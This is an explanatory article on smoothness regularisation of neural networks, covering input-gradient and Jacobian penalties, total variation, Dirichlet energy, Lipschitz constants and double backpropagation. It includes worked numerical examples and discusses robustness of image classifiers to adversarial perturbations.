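# Smoothness regularisation of neural networks against input perturbations

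## What it means for a network to be smooth in its input

Smoothness regularisation trains neural networks so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Training adjusts a network to lower the loss, a score that measures how wrong its predictions are. A smoothness regulariser is a term added to the loss that grows when the network responds strongly to slight changes in its input. Researchers add such terms mainly to improve accuracy on new data and to make networks harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. These methods include double backpropagation (a penalty on the derivative of the loss), penalties on the derivatives of the outputs, contractive autoencoders, training on noisy or deliberately altered inputs, and virtual adversarial training. All of them use a few quantities from calculus that measure how fast a function changes.

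### The network as a function of its input

A network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x and parameters θ, which are the network's adjustable weights. The input is a list of d numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A classifier turns x into one raw score, called a logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The loss ℓ compares the probabilities with the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

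Ordinary training keeps the inputs fixed and moves the parameters. Backpropagation computes the derivative of ℓ with respect to θ, and the optimiser takes a small step downhill. Nothing in the procedure directly concerns what the network does to an image that lies very close to a training image. To study smoothness in the input one holds θ still and moves x. (The loss can also be smooth or rough as a function of θ, but that is a separate subject.)

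A network is smooth in its input if small input changes do not lead to large output changes. The thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) uses this meaning and treats the preference for smooth functions as a form of Occam's razor, since many functions fit the training data and the smooth ones are, in this sense, the simple ones. In mathematics, "smooth" often means that a function has many continuous derivatives. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* that this definition is not much use here, because differentiability is a very local property and a differentiable function can still rise sharply over a tiny distance.

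Two kinds of derivative do most of the work. The input gradient ∇ℓ(x) is a vector with d entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one component of x changes. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input component; for ten logits and 3,072 inputs it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The chain rule connects them. With cross-entropy loss,

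∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y),

where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient of the loss is therefore a single weighted combination of the Jacobian's ten rows. A penalty on it restrains the model in one direction only, as *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) notes, though at a much lower cost than a penalty on the whole matrix.

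Derivatives predict what a small perturbation δ will do through the Taylor expansion:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The first two terms are the first-order expansion. Adding the last term, where H (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives, gives the second-order expansion. Consider a toy classifier with a single input x, the logit 10x, and the loss log(1 + e^(−10x)). At x = 0 the loss is 0.693, its slope is −5 and its second derivative is 25. If x moves to −0.1, the first-order expansion gives 1.193 and the second-order one 1.318, while the true loss is 1.313. If x moves to −0.5, they give 3.19 and 6.32, while the true loss is 5.01. Much of the theory of smoothness penalties is about one of these two expansions, and it is only as reliable as that expansion is at the perturbation size in question.

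### Why small sensitivity is desirable

Two photographs that differ only by slight noise should nearly always get the same label, but networks that classify ordinary test images very well violate this badly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with no special protection, and it misclassified 4.07% of the test images. When an attack could move each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1, which they describe as just visible to the eye, the error rose to 53.98%. When the attack could instead change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, the error was 100%.

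Those numbers are from 2018, but *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) still lists vulnerability to small perturbations as one of two fundamental challenges that limit the use of deep networks in high-stakes settings.

Less sensitivity is not always better. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly smooth but useless. A classifier's output has to change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, and a regulariser can only influence where and how abruptly it changes.

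### Measuring the size of a gradient or a Jacobian

To penalise a gradient one needs a single number for its size, and the right number depends on which perturbations one has in mind. Suppose the perturbation δ has size at most ε in some norm. To first order, the most it can raise the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which Lunk and colleagues define as

‖g‖⋆ = the largest value of g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

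If the Euclidean length of δ is limited, the best direction is along the gradient, and the dual norm is also the Euclidean length. If the size of δ's largest component is limited (the maximum norm), the attacker can move every component by the full amount, each with the sign of the matching gradient entry, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

The difference is large in high dimensions. If each of the 3,072 entries of an input gradient equals 0.01, the gradient's Euclidean length is 0.55 and the sum of its absolute values is 30.7. With ε = 8/255, a Euclidean perturbation raises the loss by about 0.017 to first order. A maximum-norm perturbation raises it by about 0.96, so even a gradient with small entries can lead to a wrong answer.

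Two matrix norms are common. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, so it measures sensitivity in the worst direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and measures sensitivity over all directions together. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5. For a unit vector in a random direction, the mean squared stretch is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs. For this matrix that is 25/2 = 12.5, compared with a squared stretch of 16 in the worst direction.

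With two inputs, the worst direction is hardly worse than a typical one, but for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 3,072 inputs, it is much worse. The Jacobian has only ten rows, so at most ten independent input directions affect the logits to first order, and the squared stretch in the worst direction is at least a tenth of the squared Frobenius norm. In a random direction, the squared stretch averages 1/3,072 of the squared norm. The worst direction is therefore at least 307 times as bad as the average one in squared terms, or about 17 times in length. This partly explains how a network can be robust to random noise and still fail on adversarial examples.

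### Total variation, Dirichlet energy and the Lipschitz constant

A norm gives the size of the gradient at one point. A regulariser has to summarise it over all the inputs of interest, and here Finlay and colleagues set out three classical options. For a function f with one output on a domain X:

- total variation is the integral of the gradient's norm, ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖ dx;
- Dirichlet energy is the integral of its square, ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² dx;
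- the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different points in X.

The first two are the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the gradient. By Rademacher's theorem, the Lipschitz constant is the L∞ norm if X is convex, meaning that it equals the largest gradient norm over X (ignoring sets of zero volume). Convexity matters because the Lipschitz constant compares the change in f with the straight-line distance between two points. If the line between them leaves X, f can change a lot from one point to the other even though its gradient stays moderate along a longer path inside X. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient, and a suitable matrix norm replaces the vector norm.

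Dirichlet energy comes from the theory of harmonic functions, which minimise it among functions with the same boundary values. Geometrically, a function with low energy has a nearly flat graph. On the unit cube, the graph of f is a surface whose volume is the integral of √(1 + ‖∇f‖²), which is about 1 plus half the Dirichlet energy when the gradient is small. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) uses this approximation to justify Dirichlet energy as a measure of complexity.

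The three measures can give very different results, even in one dimension. Suppose X is the interval from 0 to 1. One function is a ramp that starts at 0, climbs to 1 over a stretch of width 0.1, and then stays at 1. Its slope is 10 on a tenth of the interval and 0 elsewhere. Another function is a sawtooth with slope +10 or −10 across the whole interval.

| Function on [0, 1] | Total variation | Dirichlet energy | Lipschitz constant |
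|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp from 0 to 1, width 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ramp from 0 to 1, width 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sawtooth, slope ±10 throughout | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The Lipschitz constant is the same for the sawtooth and the wider ramp, although the sawtooth changes everywhere and the ramp changes in only one place. Dirichlet energy is the same for the sawtooth and the narrower ramp. Total variation adds up all the rises and falls, however sudden, so it is exactly 1 for the straight line and both ramps.

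A ramp that rises by 1 over a width w has slope 1/w. Its total variation is w × 1/w = 1 for every w, while its Dirichlet energy is w × 1/w² = 1/w and its Lipschitz constant is 1/w. As w shrinks to zero, the ramp becomes a jump. Total variation stays at 1, but the other two grow without limit. Statisticians therefore use total variation when they expect jumps in the function they are estimating. Hu, Green and Tibshirani (2022) argue in *The Voronoigram* that methods built on squared derivatives cannot accommodate discontinuities and do poorly when a function is smooth in some regions and wiggly in others.

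On a domain of volume one the measures still constrain each other:

(total variation)² ≤ Dirichlet energy ≤ total variation × Lipschitz constant.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant therefore limits the other two measures as well, but limiting total variation limits neither of the others. The same inequalities hold for averages over a set of images instead of a volume. In real networks, the gap between the average and maximum gradient norms can be wide. Finlay and colleagues report that, for their unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, the Euclidean norm of the loss gradient averaged 1.90 over the test images and reached 85.21 on the worst of them. The average squared norm must then lie between 3.6 and 162.

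All these numbers also depend on the input's units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every gradient is 255 times smaller, even though the network does the same thing.

### Total variation and the size of the decision boundary

A classifier's final decision between two classes can be written as a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between them. Its gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it does not exist. Any such function has infinite Dirichlet energy and an infinite Lipschitz constant, but its total variation is finite and equals the size of the boundary.

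If f is 1 inside a disc of radius ¼ in the unit square and 0 outside, and the edge is blurred into a ramp over a narrow ring of width w around the circle, then the gradient has norm 1/w in the ring and 0 elsewhere. The ring's area is the circumference times w. The total variation is the gradient norm times this area, so w cancels and leaves the circumference, π/2 or about 1.57, however thin the ring is. A more general definition of total variation, which doesn't use gradients, covers the limit w = 0. The same argument gives the boundary's surface area in three dimensions and its (d − 1)-dimensional analogue, usually called the perimeter, in d dimensions.

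A decision region with a ragged edge thus has higher total variation than one with a clean edge, even if the two regions agree on every training point. Total variation is finite for the networks in common use. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) states that the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces inside any bounded region.

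The coarea formula extends this picture to classifiers that output a probability. For each threshold t, the region where f(x) > t has a perimeter, and the total variation of f is the integral of these perimeters over all thresholds. When f takes values between 0 and 1, this integral is the mean perimeter over thresholds in that range. *Optimality Bounds for a Variational Relaxation of the Image Partitioning Problem* (2011) explains this interpretation for the problem of dividing an image into regions.

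The choice of norm also matters. If we measure the gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, the dual of the maximum norm, then a stretch of boundary parallel to an axis adds its ordinary length to the penalty, while a diagonal stretch adds √2 times its length. Lunk and colleagues use this to explain why training against maximum-norm attacks leads to boundaries with axis-parallel parts and gradients with many entries near zero.

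A variant for finite data needs no gradients. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) take the share of each class's data that lies on its own side of the boundary but within a distance ε of it, and divide by ε. This gives a perimeter weighted by how much data lies near the boundary, and they prove that using it as a regulariser is exactly equivalent to adversarial training.

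### What an average over training points measures

Integrating over a space with 3,072 dimensions is infeasible, so practical methods average the size of the gradient over the training points. Finlay and colleagues replace the total-variation integral with the mean of ‖∇ℓ(xᵢ)‖ over the training set, and *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) defines a network's "geometric complexity" as the Dirichlet energy of its logits, averaged in the same way. One advantage of such an average is that it can be computed exactly for a given network and dataset, whereas only loose upper bounds are available for the Lipschitz constant.

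If the data have density p(x), however, the average approximates the weighted integral ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖ p(x) dx, so a steep slope counts for almost nothing unless there are data nearby. Hu and colleagues use the disc as their test case, and in one of their set-ups the density near the circle is only 0.295, against 1 for evenly spread data. A blurred version of the disc whose edge falls inside this low-density region has a total variation of 1.57 unweighted and about 0.46 when weighted by data density. Other ways of estimating total variation from data weight it differently. Hu and colleagues note that summing the differences in f over all pairs of points within a fixed distance gives a limit that involves p². Their own estimator, which compares neighbouring cells in a partition of the space around the points, converges to unweighted total variation.

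Hu and colleagues expect the weighting to help when the true function varies most where data are scarce, and to hurt when it varies most where data are dense. If the classes form separate clusters, the true boundary runs through a sparse region, and a weighted penalty leaves the network free to switch classes there, as it should. It is unclear how often real image data form such clusters.

The more serious problem is that estimates made at the data points can miss steep changes between them. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 on a ramp of width 0.001, placed at random on the interval from 0 to 1, and be flat elsewhere. If 100 data points are scattered evenly at random over the interval, about nine times in ten none lands on the ramp, and the estimates of total variation, Dirichlet energy and the Lipschitz constant are all zero. If exactly one point lands there, the estimate of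 total variation is 10. Over many draws, this estimate averages to the correct value, 1. That helps little in training, because the points are chosen first and the optimiser then adjusts the function to make the estimate at those points small.

In two or more dimensions, even an exact integral would not fully solve this. Hu and colleagues construct a function f that equals the correct value yᵢ inside a ball of radius r around each training point and 0 everywhere else. It fits the training data perfectly, but each ball adds a perimeter proportional to r^(d−1), so the total variation approaches zero as r shrinks. In the plane, a thousand balls of radius one millionth with the value 1 have a total variation of about 0.006. Dirichlet energy fails in the same way, since a cone-shaped spike of height 1 and radius r in three dimensions has energy proportional to r. The Lipschitz constant does detect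 such spikes, because their slope, 1/r, grows as r shrinks. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only functions that are constant on each cell of their partition. Something similar presumably protects neural networks, since their architecture and training, rather than the penalty, make such spikes hard to reach.

The Lipschitz constant therefore seems like the right quantity to control, but it is hard to measure. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over the training data can greatly underestimate it, because the true maximum is over the entire domain. The standard upper bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms, can be much too large. It is a valid bound because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, and common activation functions have constant 1. But suppose one layer keeps the first of two coordinates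 and sets the second to zero, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 1, so the bound is 1, but the composition is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Finlay and colleagues note that the gap between the bound and the true constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Enforcing such a bound everywhere can make a network fit the data worse. Rosca and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on "two moons", a toy problem in which the points form two interlocking crescents in the plane. With a penalty on the gradient near the data, the classifier could still separate the crescents. With spectral normalisation, which limits the slope over the whole plane by holding each layer's spectral norm at 1, it fitted the data badly. Raising the permitted constant to 10 gave a much better fit, and so did rescaling the data. They attribute the poor fit to the global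 constraint, which forces the function to be smooth where there are no data and uses up the network's flexibility there.

Total variation can be bounded globally in special cases. In *Estimatable variation neural networks and their application to ODEs*, Lukáčová-Medviďová and Schneider (2024) construct networks as sums of monotone functions, whose variation can be bounded from their highest and lowest values without integration. Their general decomposition uses one monotone function for each of the 2^d patterns of rising and falling directions for d inputs. They designed the method for functions of a few variables that solve differential equations, and it should not be expected to work for images.

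### Other uses of the name, and the habit of squaring

"Total variation" has two other meanings in the same literature. In image processing, it describes a single image, treated as a function from position to brightness, and adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A well-known way to remove noise is to find an image that is close to the noisy one but has small total variation. *Geometric properties of solutions to the total variation denoising problem* (2016) studies what such images look like. The formula is the same as for a classifier, but its domain is the two coordinates of position rather than the space of all possible images. A plain grey square therefore has zero total variation as an image, even though a network's input gradient there can be huge.

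In probability theory, total variation is a distance between two distributions, equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.3 apart. This definition involves no derivative, but the term can cause confusion because the distance could sensibly be used to measure how far a classifier's predicted probabilities move when its input moves.

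Most smoothness penalties for neural networks square the gradient or the Jacobian's entries before averaging, so they penalise Dirichlet energy, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, rather than total variation in any of these senses. This is partly for convenience, since a sum of squares is easy to differentiate and an unsquared norm has a kink at zero, but squaring also affects the result. Suppose the gradient norms at two training points are 1 and 9. Changing both to 5 leaves the average norm at 5 but cuts the average square from 41 to 25. A squared penalty therefore acts most strongly on the steepest points and barely affects gradients that are already small. An unsquared penalty acts equally strongly on both, and can reduce many gradients to exactly zero while a few stay steep. Finlay and colleagues are among those who penalise the unsquared norm instead. One-step adversarial training does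 the same, to first order in the size of the perturbation.

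## Double backpropagation, the penalty on the gradient of the loss

One of the earliest smoothness penalties for neural networks comes from character recognition. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added a term to the training objective that penalises a network when small changes in its input change its output. They called the method double backpropagation and reported that it improved accuracy on characters outside the training set. They returned to it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), and researchers have rediscovered variants of it several times since.

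For a training example x with label y, the method minimises

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²,

averaged over the training set. Here ∇ℓ is the input gradient of the loss, the norm is Euclidean, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the Dirichlet energy of the loss, estimated at the training points. Drucker and Le Cun describe their extra term as a function of the Jacobian, which amounts to the same thing, since the input gradient is the transposed Jacobian times the network's error on that example.

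Weight decay, an older and simpler regulariser, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In a linear model f(x) = w·x, the derivative of the output with respect to x is w, so weight decay penalises the squared derivative. With nonlinear units, the derivative also depends on the input, so penalising the weights is no longer the same as penalising the derivative. A single unit tanh(wx) at x = 1 has slope 0.42 when w = 1, but only 0.0009 when w = 5, because tanh is almost flat there. The weight decay penalty is 25 times as large for the second unit, although its output hardly responds to a small change at this input.

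### Backpropagating through a backward pass

The penalty is difficult to optimise because gradient descent has to differentiate ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² with respect to the weights, and ∇ℓ(x) is itself computed by a backward pass. Drucker and Le Cun worked out the formulas for this derivative in networks with one hidden layer. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, derives them for a very general class of networks. He uses "double backpropagation" for the computation alone, which training requires whenever the objective contains an input derivative, and calls the penalty above "classical" double backpropagation.

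Consider a network of L layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias (a constant for each unit) and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result. One training step then has four passes:

1. The forward pass goes from the input to the loss and stores the values at every layer.
2. The backward pass starts from the loss's derivative with respect to the output and goes down through the layers. At each one it multiplies by σ′, the slope of the activation function, and by the transpose of W. Ordinary training can stop at the first layer's weights, but here the pass continues to the input and yields g = ∇ℓ(x).
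3. The "backward-backward" pass starts from 2g, the derivative of ‖g‖² with respect to g, and retraces the second pass in reverse, from the input up to the output. It multiplies by W and then by σ′ at each layer.
4. The "forward-backward" pass goes down from the output once more, as in ordinary backpropagation. At each layer it also collects a term with σ″, the second derivative of the activation function, because the slopes σ′ that the second pass used depend on the values from the first.

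The first two passes, laid end to end, form a network of twice the depth whose output is the penalty. The last two passes are ordinary backpropagation through this longer network, a view that Etmann credits to Drucker and Le Cun. Every weight matrix appears twice in it, once as W and once transposed, so the derivative with respect to each weight is a sum of two parts. The third pass computes how the original network's output would change, to first order, if the input moved along 2g.

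A network with one input x and one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. The hidden unit receives z = wx and outputs h = tanh(z), the network outputs f = vh, and the loss is ½(f − y)². With w = 2, v = 2, y = 0 and x = 0.2747, h ≈ 0.5. The first derivative of tanh at z is then 1 − h² ≈ 0.75, and the second is −2h(1 − h²) ≈ −0.75.

| Pass | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | z = wx | 0.549 |
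| | h = tanh(z) | 0.5 |
| | f = vh | 1 |
| Backward | derivative of the loss with respect to f: f − y | 1 |
| | with respect to h: 1 × v | 2 |
| | with respect to z: 2 × 0.75 | 1.5 |
| | with respect to x: 1.5 × w | g = 3, so the penalty g² is 9 |
| Backward-backward | start from 2g | 6 |
| | multiply by w | 12 |
| | multiply by the slope 0.75 | 9 |
| | multiply by v | 18 |
| Forward-backward | derivative of the penalty with respect to f | 18 |
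| | with respect to h: 18 × v | 36 |
| | with respect to z: 36 × 0.75, plus 12 × 2 × (−0.75) | 27 − 18 = 9 |

The −18 in the last row is the σ″ term, which is the product of the 12 from the third pass, the 2 from the second pass and the second derivative of tanh.

The weight w occurs in z = wx and again in g = 1.5w. The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is therefore 9 × 0.2747 from the first plus 6 × 1.5 from the second, or 11.47. The weight v occurs in f = vh and in the derivative of the loss with respect to h, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to v is 18 × 0.5 plus 9 × 1, or 18. For y = 0 the penalty is v⁴h²(1 − h²)²w², and differentiating this directly gives the same two values.

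The loss alone has derivatives 0.41 and 0.5 with respect to w and v. With λ = 0.1, the penalty raises them to 1.56 and 2.3. After one descent step of size 0.1, the input gradient falls from 3 to 2.11, compared with 2.78 after a step on the loss alone.

With a softmax and cross-entropy, the procedure differs from the squared-error example only at the top of the network. The backward pass starts from p − y at the logits, and the step from the third pass to the fourth multiplies by the Fisher matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, instead of by 1.

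Etmann estimates the computation in a training step by counting how often the step applies a layer's linear map or its transpose, which takes most of the time in most networks. For a network of L layers, ordinary training needs L operations for the forward pass and L − 1 for the backward pass, because it doesn't need the derivative with respect to the input. The total is 2L − 1. Double backpropagation needs L for each of its first three passes and L − 1 for the last, or 4L − 1 in total. A network of 50 layers goes from 99 operations to 199. The count stays this low because the second pass computes the input gradient and its intermediate values also give the weight derivatives of the ordinary loss. If the penalty is on some other derivative, the second pass can't be reused this way, and the total is generally 5L − 2.

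### Networks with ReLU units

A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so σ″ is zero except at the kink, where it is undefined. This simplifies the fourth pass, but it also raises doubt about whether gradient descent can work on the penalty at all.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The Jacobian of the logits is therefore constant within a region and jumps at its border. The loss gradient, Jᵀ(p − y), varies inside a region because p does, but it also jumps at the border. If the hidden unit in the example above were a ReLU and y were 1, the penalty would be close to 16 for z just above zero and exactly 0 for z just below.

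Etmann shows that the penalty does vary with the *weights* between jumps, so it has nonzero derivatives that training can use. As long as no unit switches on or off, the Jacobian of the logits is a product of weight matrices with some rows and columns removed, and it changes when any remaining weight changes. In the one-unit network, the slope of the output is vw while the unit is active, and the squared slope has derivative 2v²w with respect to w.

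Biases do not appear in that product, so a penalty on the slope of the logits has zero derivative with respect to every bias. Drucker and Le Cun's penalty does give the biases some gradient, but only because they affect the residual p − y.

Jumps can also make optimisation unstable, since a small step may switch a unit on or off and change the penalty abruptly. To see how serious this is, Etmann fitted a network with two hidden ReLU layers, of eight and five units, to 1,500 points on a sine curve, then varied one weight and one bias. For a single input, the derivatives of the penalty had clear jumps. Averaged over a batch of 256 inputs, they had many small jumps close together and looked almost smooth. He concludes that the standard practice of training in batches makes the discontinuities much less of a problem. The experiment is tiny, but the averaging argument does not depend on the size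 of the network.

Even when averaged over many inputs, the penalty gradient that backpropagation computes for a ReLU network can omit part of the true gradient. An example is a single ReLU unit, f = max(0, wx + b), with w = 1, b = −0.5 and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unit is active for the half of the inputs above 0.5. The average squared slope is w² times the active fraction, or w² + bw, which is smooth in both parameters. Its true derivatives are 1.5 with respect to w and 1 with respect to b. Backpropagation gets 1 and 0, because it computes the derivative separately for each input with the set of active inputs held fixed. Lowering b would switch the unit off for more inputs and reduce the average penalty, but the computed gradient omits this effect, however large the batch. With a smooth activation function, the σ″ term accounts for it. ReLU networks nevertheless train successfully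 with such penalties, so the missing part of the gradient is evidently not essential, but without it the gradient reflects only some of the ways to make the network smoother.

### Replacing the second derivative with a small step

The penalty can also be estimated without differentiating a backward pass. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, first compute the input gradient and divide it by its length to get a direction d. They then evaluate the loss a short distance h along d and use

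‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)².

The right-hand side contains only ordinary losses, so ordinary backpropagation gives its derivative with respect to the weights. The program treats d as a constant in this step, although d also depends on the weights. Ignoring this dependence makes no difference to first order, because d is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and turning slightly away from it changes the slope only to second order. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used h = 0.01.

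Before squaring, the error of the difference quotient is at most ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its first-order expansion after a move of length h. If the loss has bounded second derivatives, ω(h) is proportional to h² and the error is proportional to h. For the toy classifier with logit 10x, the loss at x = 0 has a slope of size 5, while the difference quotient gives 5.125 for a step of 0.01 and 6.20 for a step of 0.1. Normalising the direction matters because the error grows with the step length, and a step of h times the raw gradient would be ten times as long for an image whose gradient is ten times as large.

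Finlay and Oberman consider the finite-difference error an advantage. To second order, the quotient equals the gradient's length plus ½h dᵀHd, so it grows if the loss curves upwards along d. Minimising it should therefore discourage curvature as well as slope, whereas an exact penalty would not directly discourage curvature. They report that ω was much smaller in the networks they trained this way, but it was also smaller after adversarial training, so the finite step may not be the cause. The quotient also provides only weak control of curvature in principle, because it covers a single direction and downward curvature makes it smaller. A network could therefore have a small penalty even if its loss rises steeply and then levels off within the distance h.

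For ReLU networks, the finite step has another benefit. If a unit switches on between x and x + hd, the difference in loss depends on where it switches on, and hence on the bias. In the single-unit example, replacing the squared slope of f with its squared difference quotient gives an average derivative with respect to b of 1, which is the correct value. All of that signal comes from the 1% of inputs within 0.01 of the kink, so it would be noisy in small batches.

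Finlay and Oberman found the estimate about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Under Etmann's operation count, the estimate should not be faster. It needs a forward pass, a backward pass to the input, a second forward pass at x + hd, and a backward pass from each of the two losses, for a total of 5L − 2 operations. Reusing the first backward pass would reduce this to 4L − 1, the same as exact double backpropagation. The gain presumably comes from software and memory, since automatic differentiation handles an ordinary backward pass more efficiently than the derivative of one.

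Even with the shortcut, the penalty adds a lot of training time. A CIFAR-10 network took 2.06 hours to train normally and between 5.08 and 5.22 hours with the penalty, or about 2.5 times as long, matching the ratio of 5L − 2 to 2L − 1 when L is large. On ImageNet-1k, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the time rose from 20.3 hours to about 33 on four graphics cards, or only 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. These timings are from 2019, and the gap between the two methods depends heavily on the software.

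### Squared L2 and squared L1 penalties

Drucker and Le Cun's penalty uses the Euclidean (L2) norm. For maximum-norm perturbations, the dual norm is the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), so Finlay and Oberman train some networks with a penalty on ‖∇ℓ‖₁².

They derive the squared penalty from a model in which the attacker may choose a perturbation v of any size and maximises the increase in the loss ℓ minus ‖v‖²/(2δ), where δ is a positive constant. To first order, the best perturbation of size r achieves r‖∇ℓ‖⋆ − r²/(2δ), where ‖·‖⋆ is the dual norm. This is largest at r = δ‖∇ℓ‖⋆, where it equals (δ/2)‖∇ℓ‖⋆². If the size of v is instead capped at δ, the largest increase in the loss is δ‖∇ℓ‖⋆, without the square. The squared penalty thus corresponds to an attacker who makes larger changes to images with steeper losses, and the unsquared penalty to an attacker with the same size limit for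 every image.

An L1 penalty favours gradients that are concentrated on few pixels, whereas a squared L2 penalty depends only on the gradient's Euclidean length. For example, suppose two gradients have 3,072 entries and Euclidean length 1. One has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the other has entries that are all about 0.018. Both have a squared L2 norm of 1, but their squared L1 norms are 1 and 3,072. The L1 penalty also pushes every nonzero entry towards zero with the same force, while the force from a squared L2 penalty shrinks in proportion to the entry.

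The L1 version changes only the direction d in the finite-difference estimate. Each component of d is 1/√N times the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, where N is the number of inputs. This d has Euclidean length 1, and the loss rises along it at the rate ‖∇ℓ‖₁/√N. The squared quotient therefore estimates ‖∇ℓ‖₁²/N, so the same λ does not give the same penalty strength in the two versions. The estimated quantity is at most ‖∇ℓ‖₂², with equality only if all gradient entries have the same magnitude.

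Without a penalty, Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.36% of unaltered test images. The squared L2 penalty raised this to 8.03% with λ = 0.1 and to 20.31% with λ = 1, while the squared L1 penalty raised it to only 6.45% and 9.02% at the same values of λ. Part of this difference is due to the factor 1/N in the L1 penalty. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, ‖∇ℓ‖₁²/N would be about 0.64 times ‖∇ℓ‖₂², and if a few entries dominated, it would be far smaller. Both penalties made the networks harder to fool, but Finlay and Oberman tested the L1 networks against maximum-norm attacks and the L2 networks against Euclidean ones, so we cannot tell from their figures which norm gives more robustness for a given loss of accuracy.

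### The penalty fades on examples that the network fits well

When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every entry of p − y is close to zero. Since ∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y), the input gradient can then be small even if the Jacobian of the logits, J, is large. If p_c is the probability of the correct class, the length of the gradient is at most √2(1 − p_c) times the spectral norm of J.

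With two classes, the gradient's length is exactly (1 − p_c) times the slope of the gap between the two logits. Suppose this slope is 20.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Length of input gradient | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

The logits are equally steep in all four rows, yet each further 9 in the probability reduces the squared penalty by a factor of 100 and the loss by a factor of about 10. On well-fitted examples the penalty therefore vanishes faster than the loss. An unsquared penalty would shrink at the same rate as the loss and keep its relative influence. The derivative of the squared penalty with respect to the weights shrinks as quickly as the penalty itself, because the third pass starts from 2g and each of the two parts of the weight derivative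 contains one more factor that shrinks with 1 − p_c.

Making the logits steeper can lower the penalty. For a single input x = 1 whose logit gap is kx, the gradient of the loss has length k/(1 + eᵏ). This length rises until k is about 1.28 and then falls, so beyond that point, increasing k lowers the penalty. This is harmless here because the decision boundary stays at x = 0, at a distance of 1 from the example, and only the network's confidence changes.

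This is more worrying when the steepness brings the boundary close to the example. If one classifier's logit gap has slope 1 and the example is at distance 1 from the boundary, the correct class gets a probability of 0.73, and the squared gradient of the loss is 0.072. If another's has slope 1,000 and the example is at distance 0.01, the probability is 0.99995 and the squared gradient is 0.002. Double backpropagation penalises the first classifier 35 times as heavily, although a perturbation one hundredth the size fools the second.

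The first-order expansion has failed here. For the steep classifier it predicts that a move to the boundary raises the loss by 0.0005, whereas the loss actually rises by 0.69. Finlay and Oberman make the general point with a lower bound. If the classifier is certain to be right whenever the loss is below ℓ₀, then no perturbation smaller than ε can fool it as long as

(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖⋆ ≥ ε.

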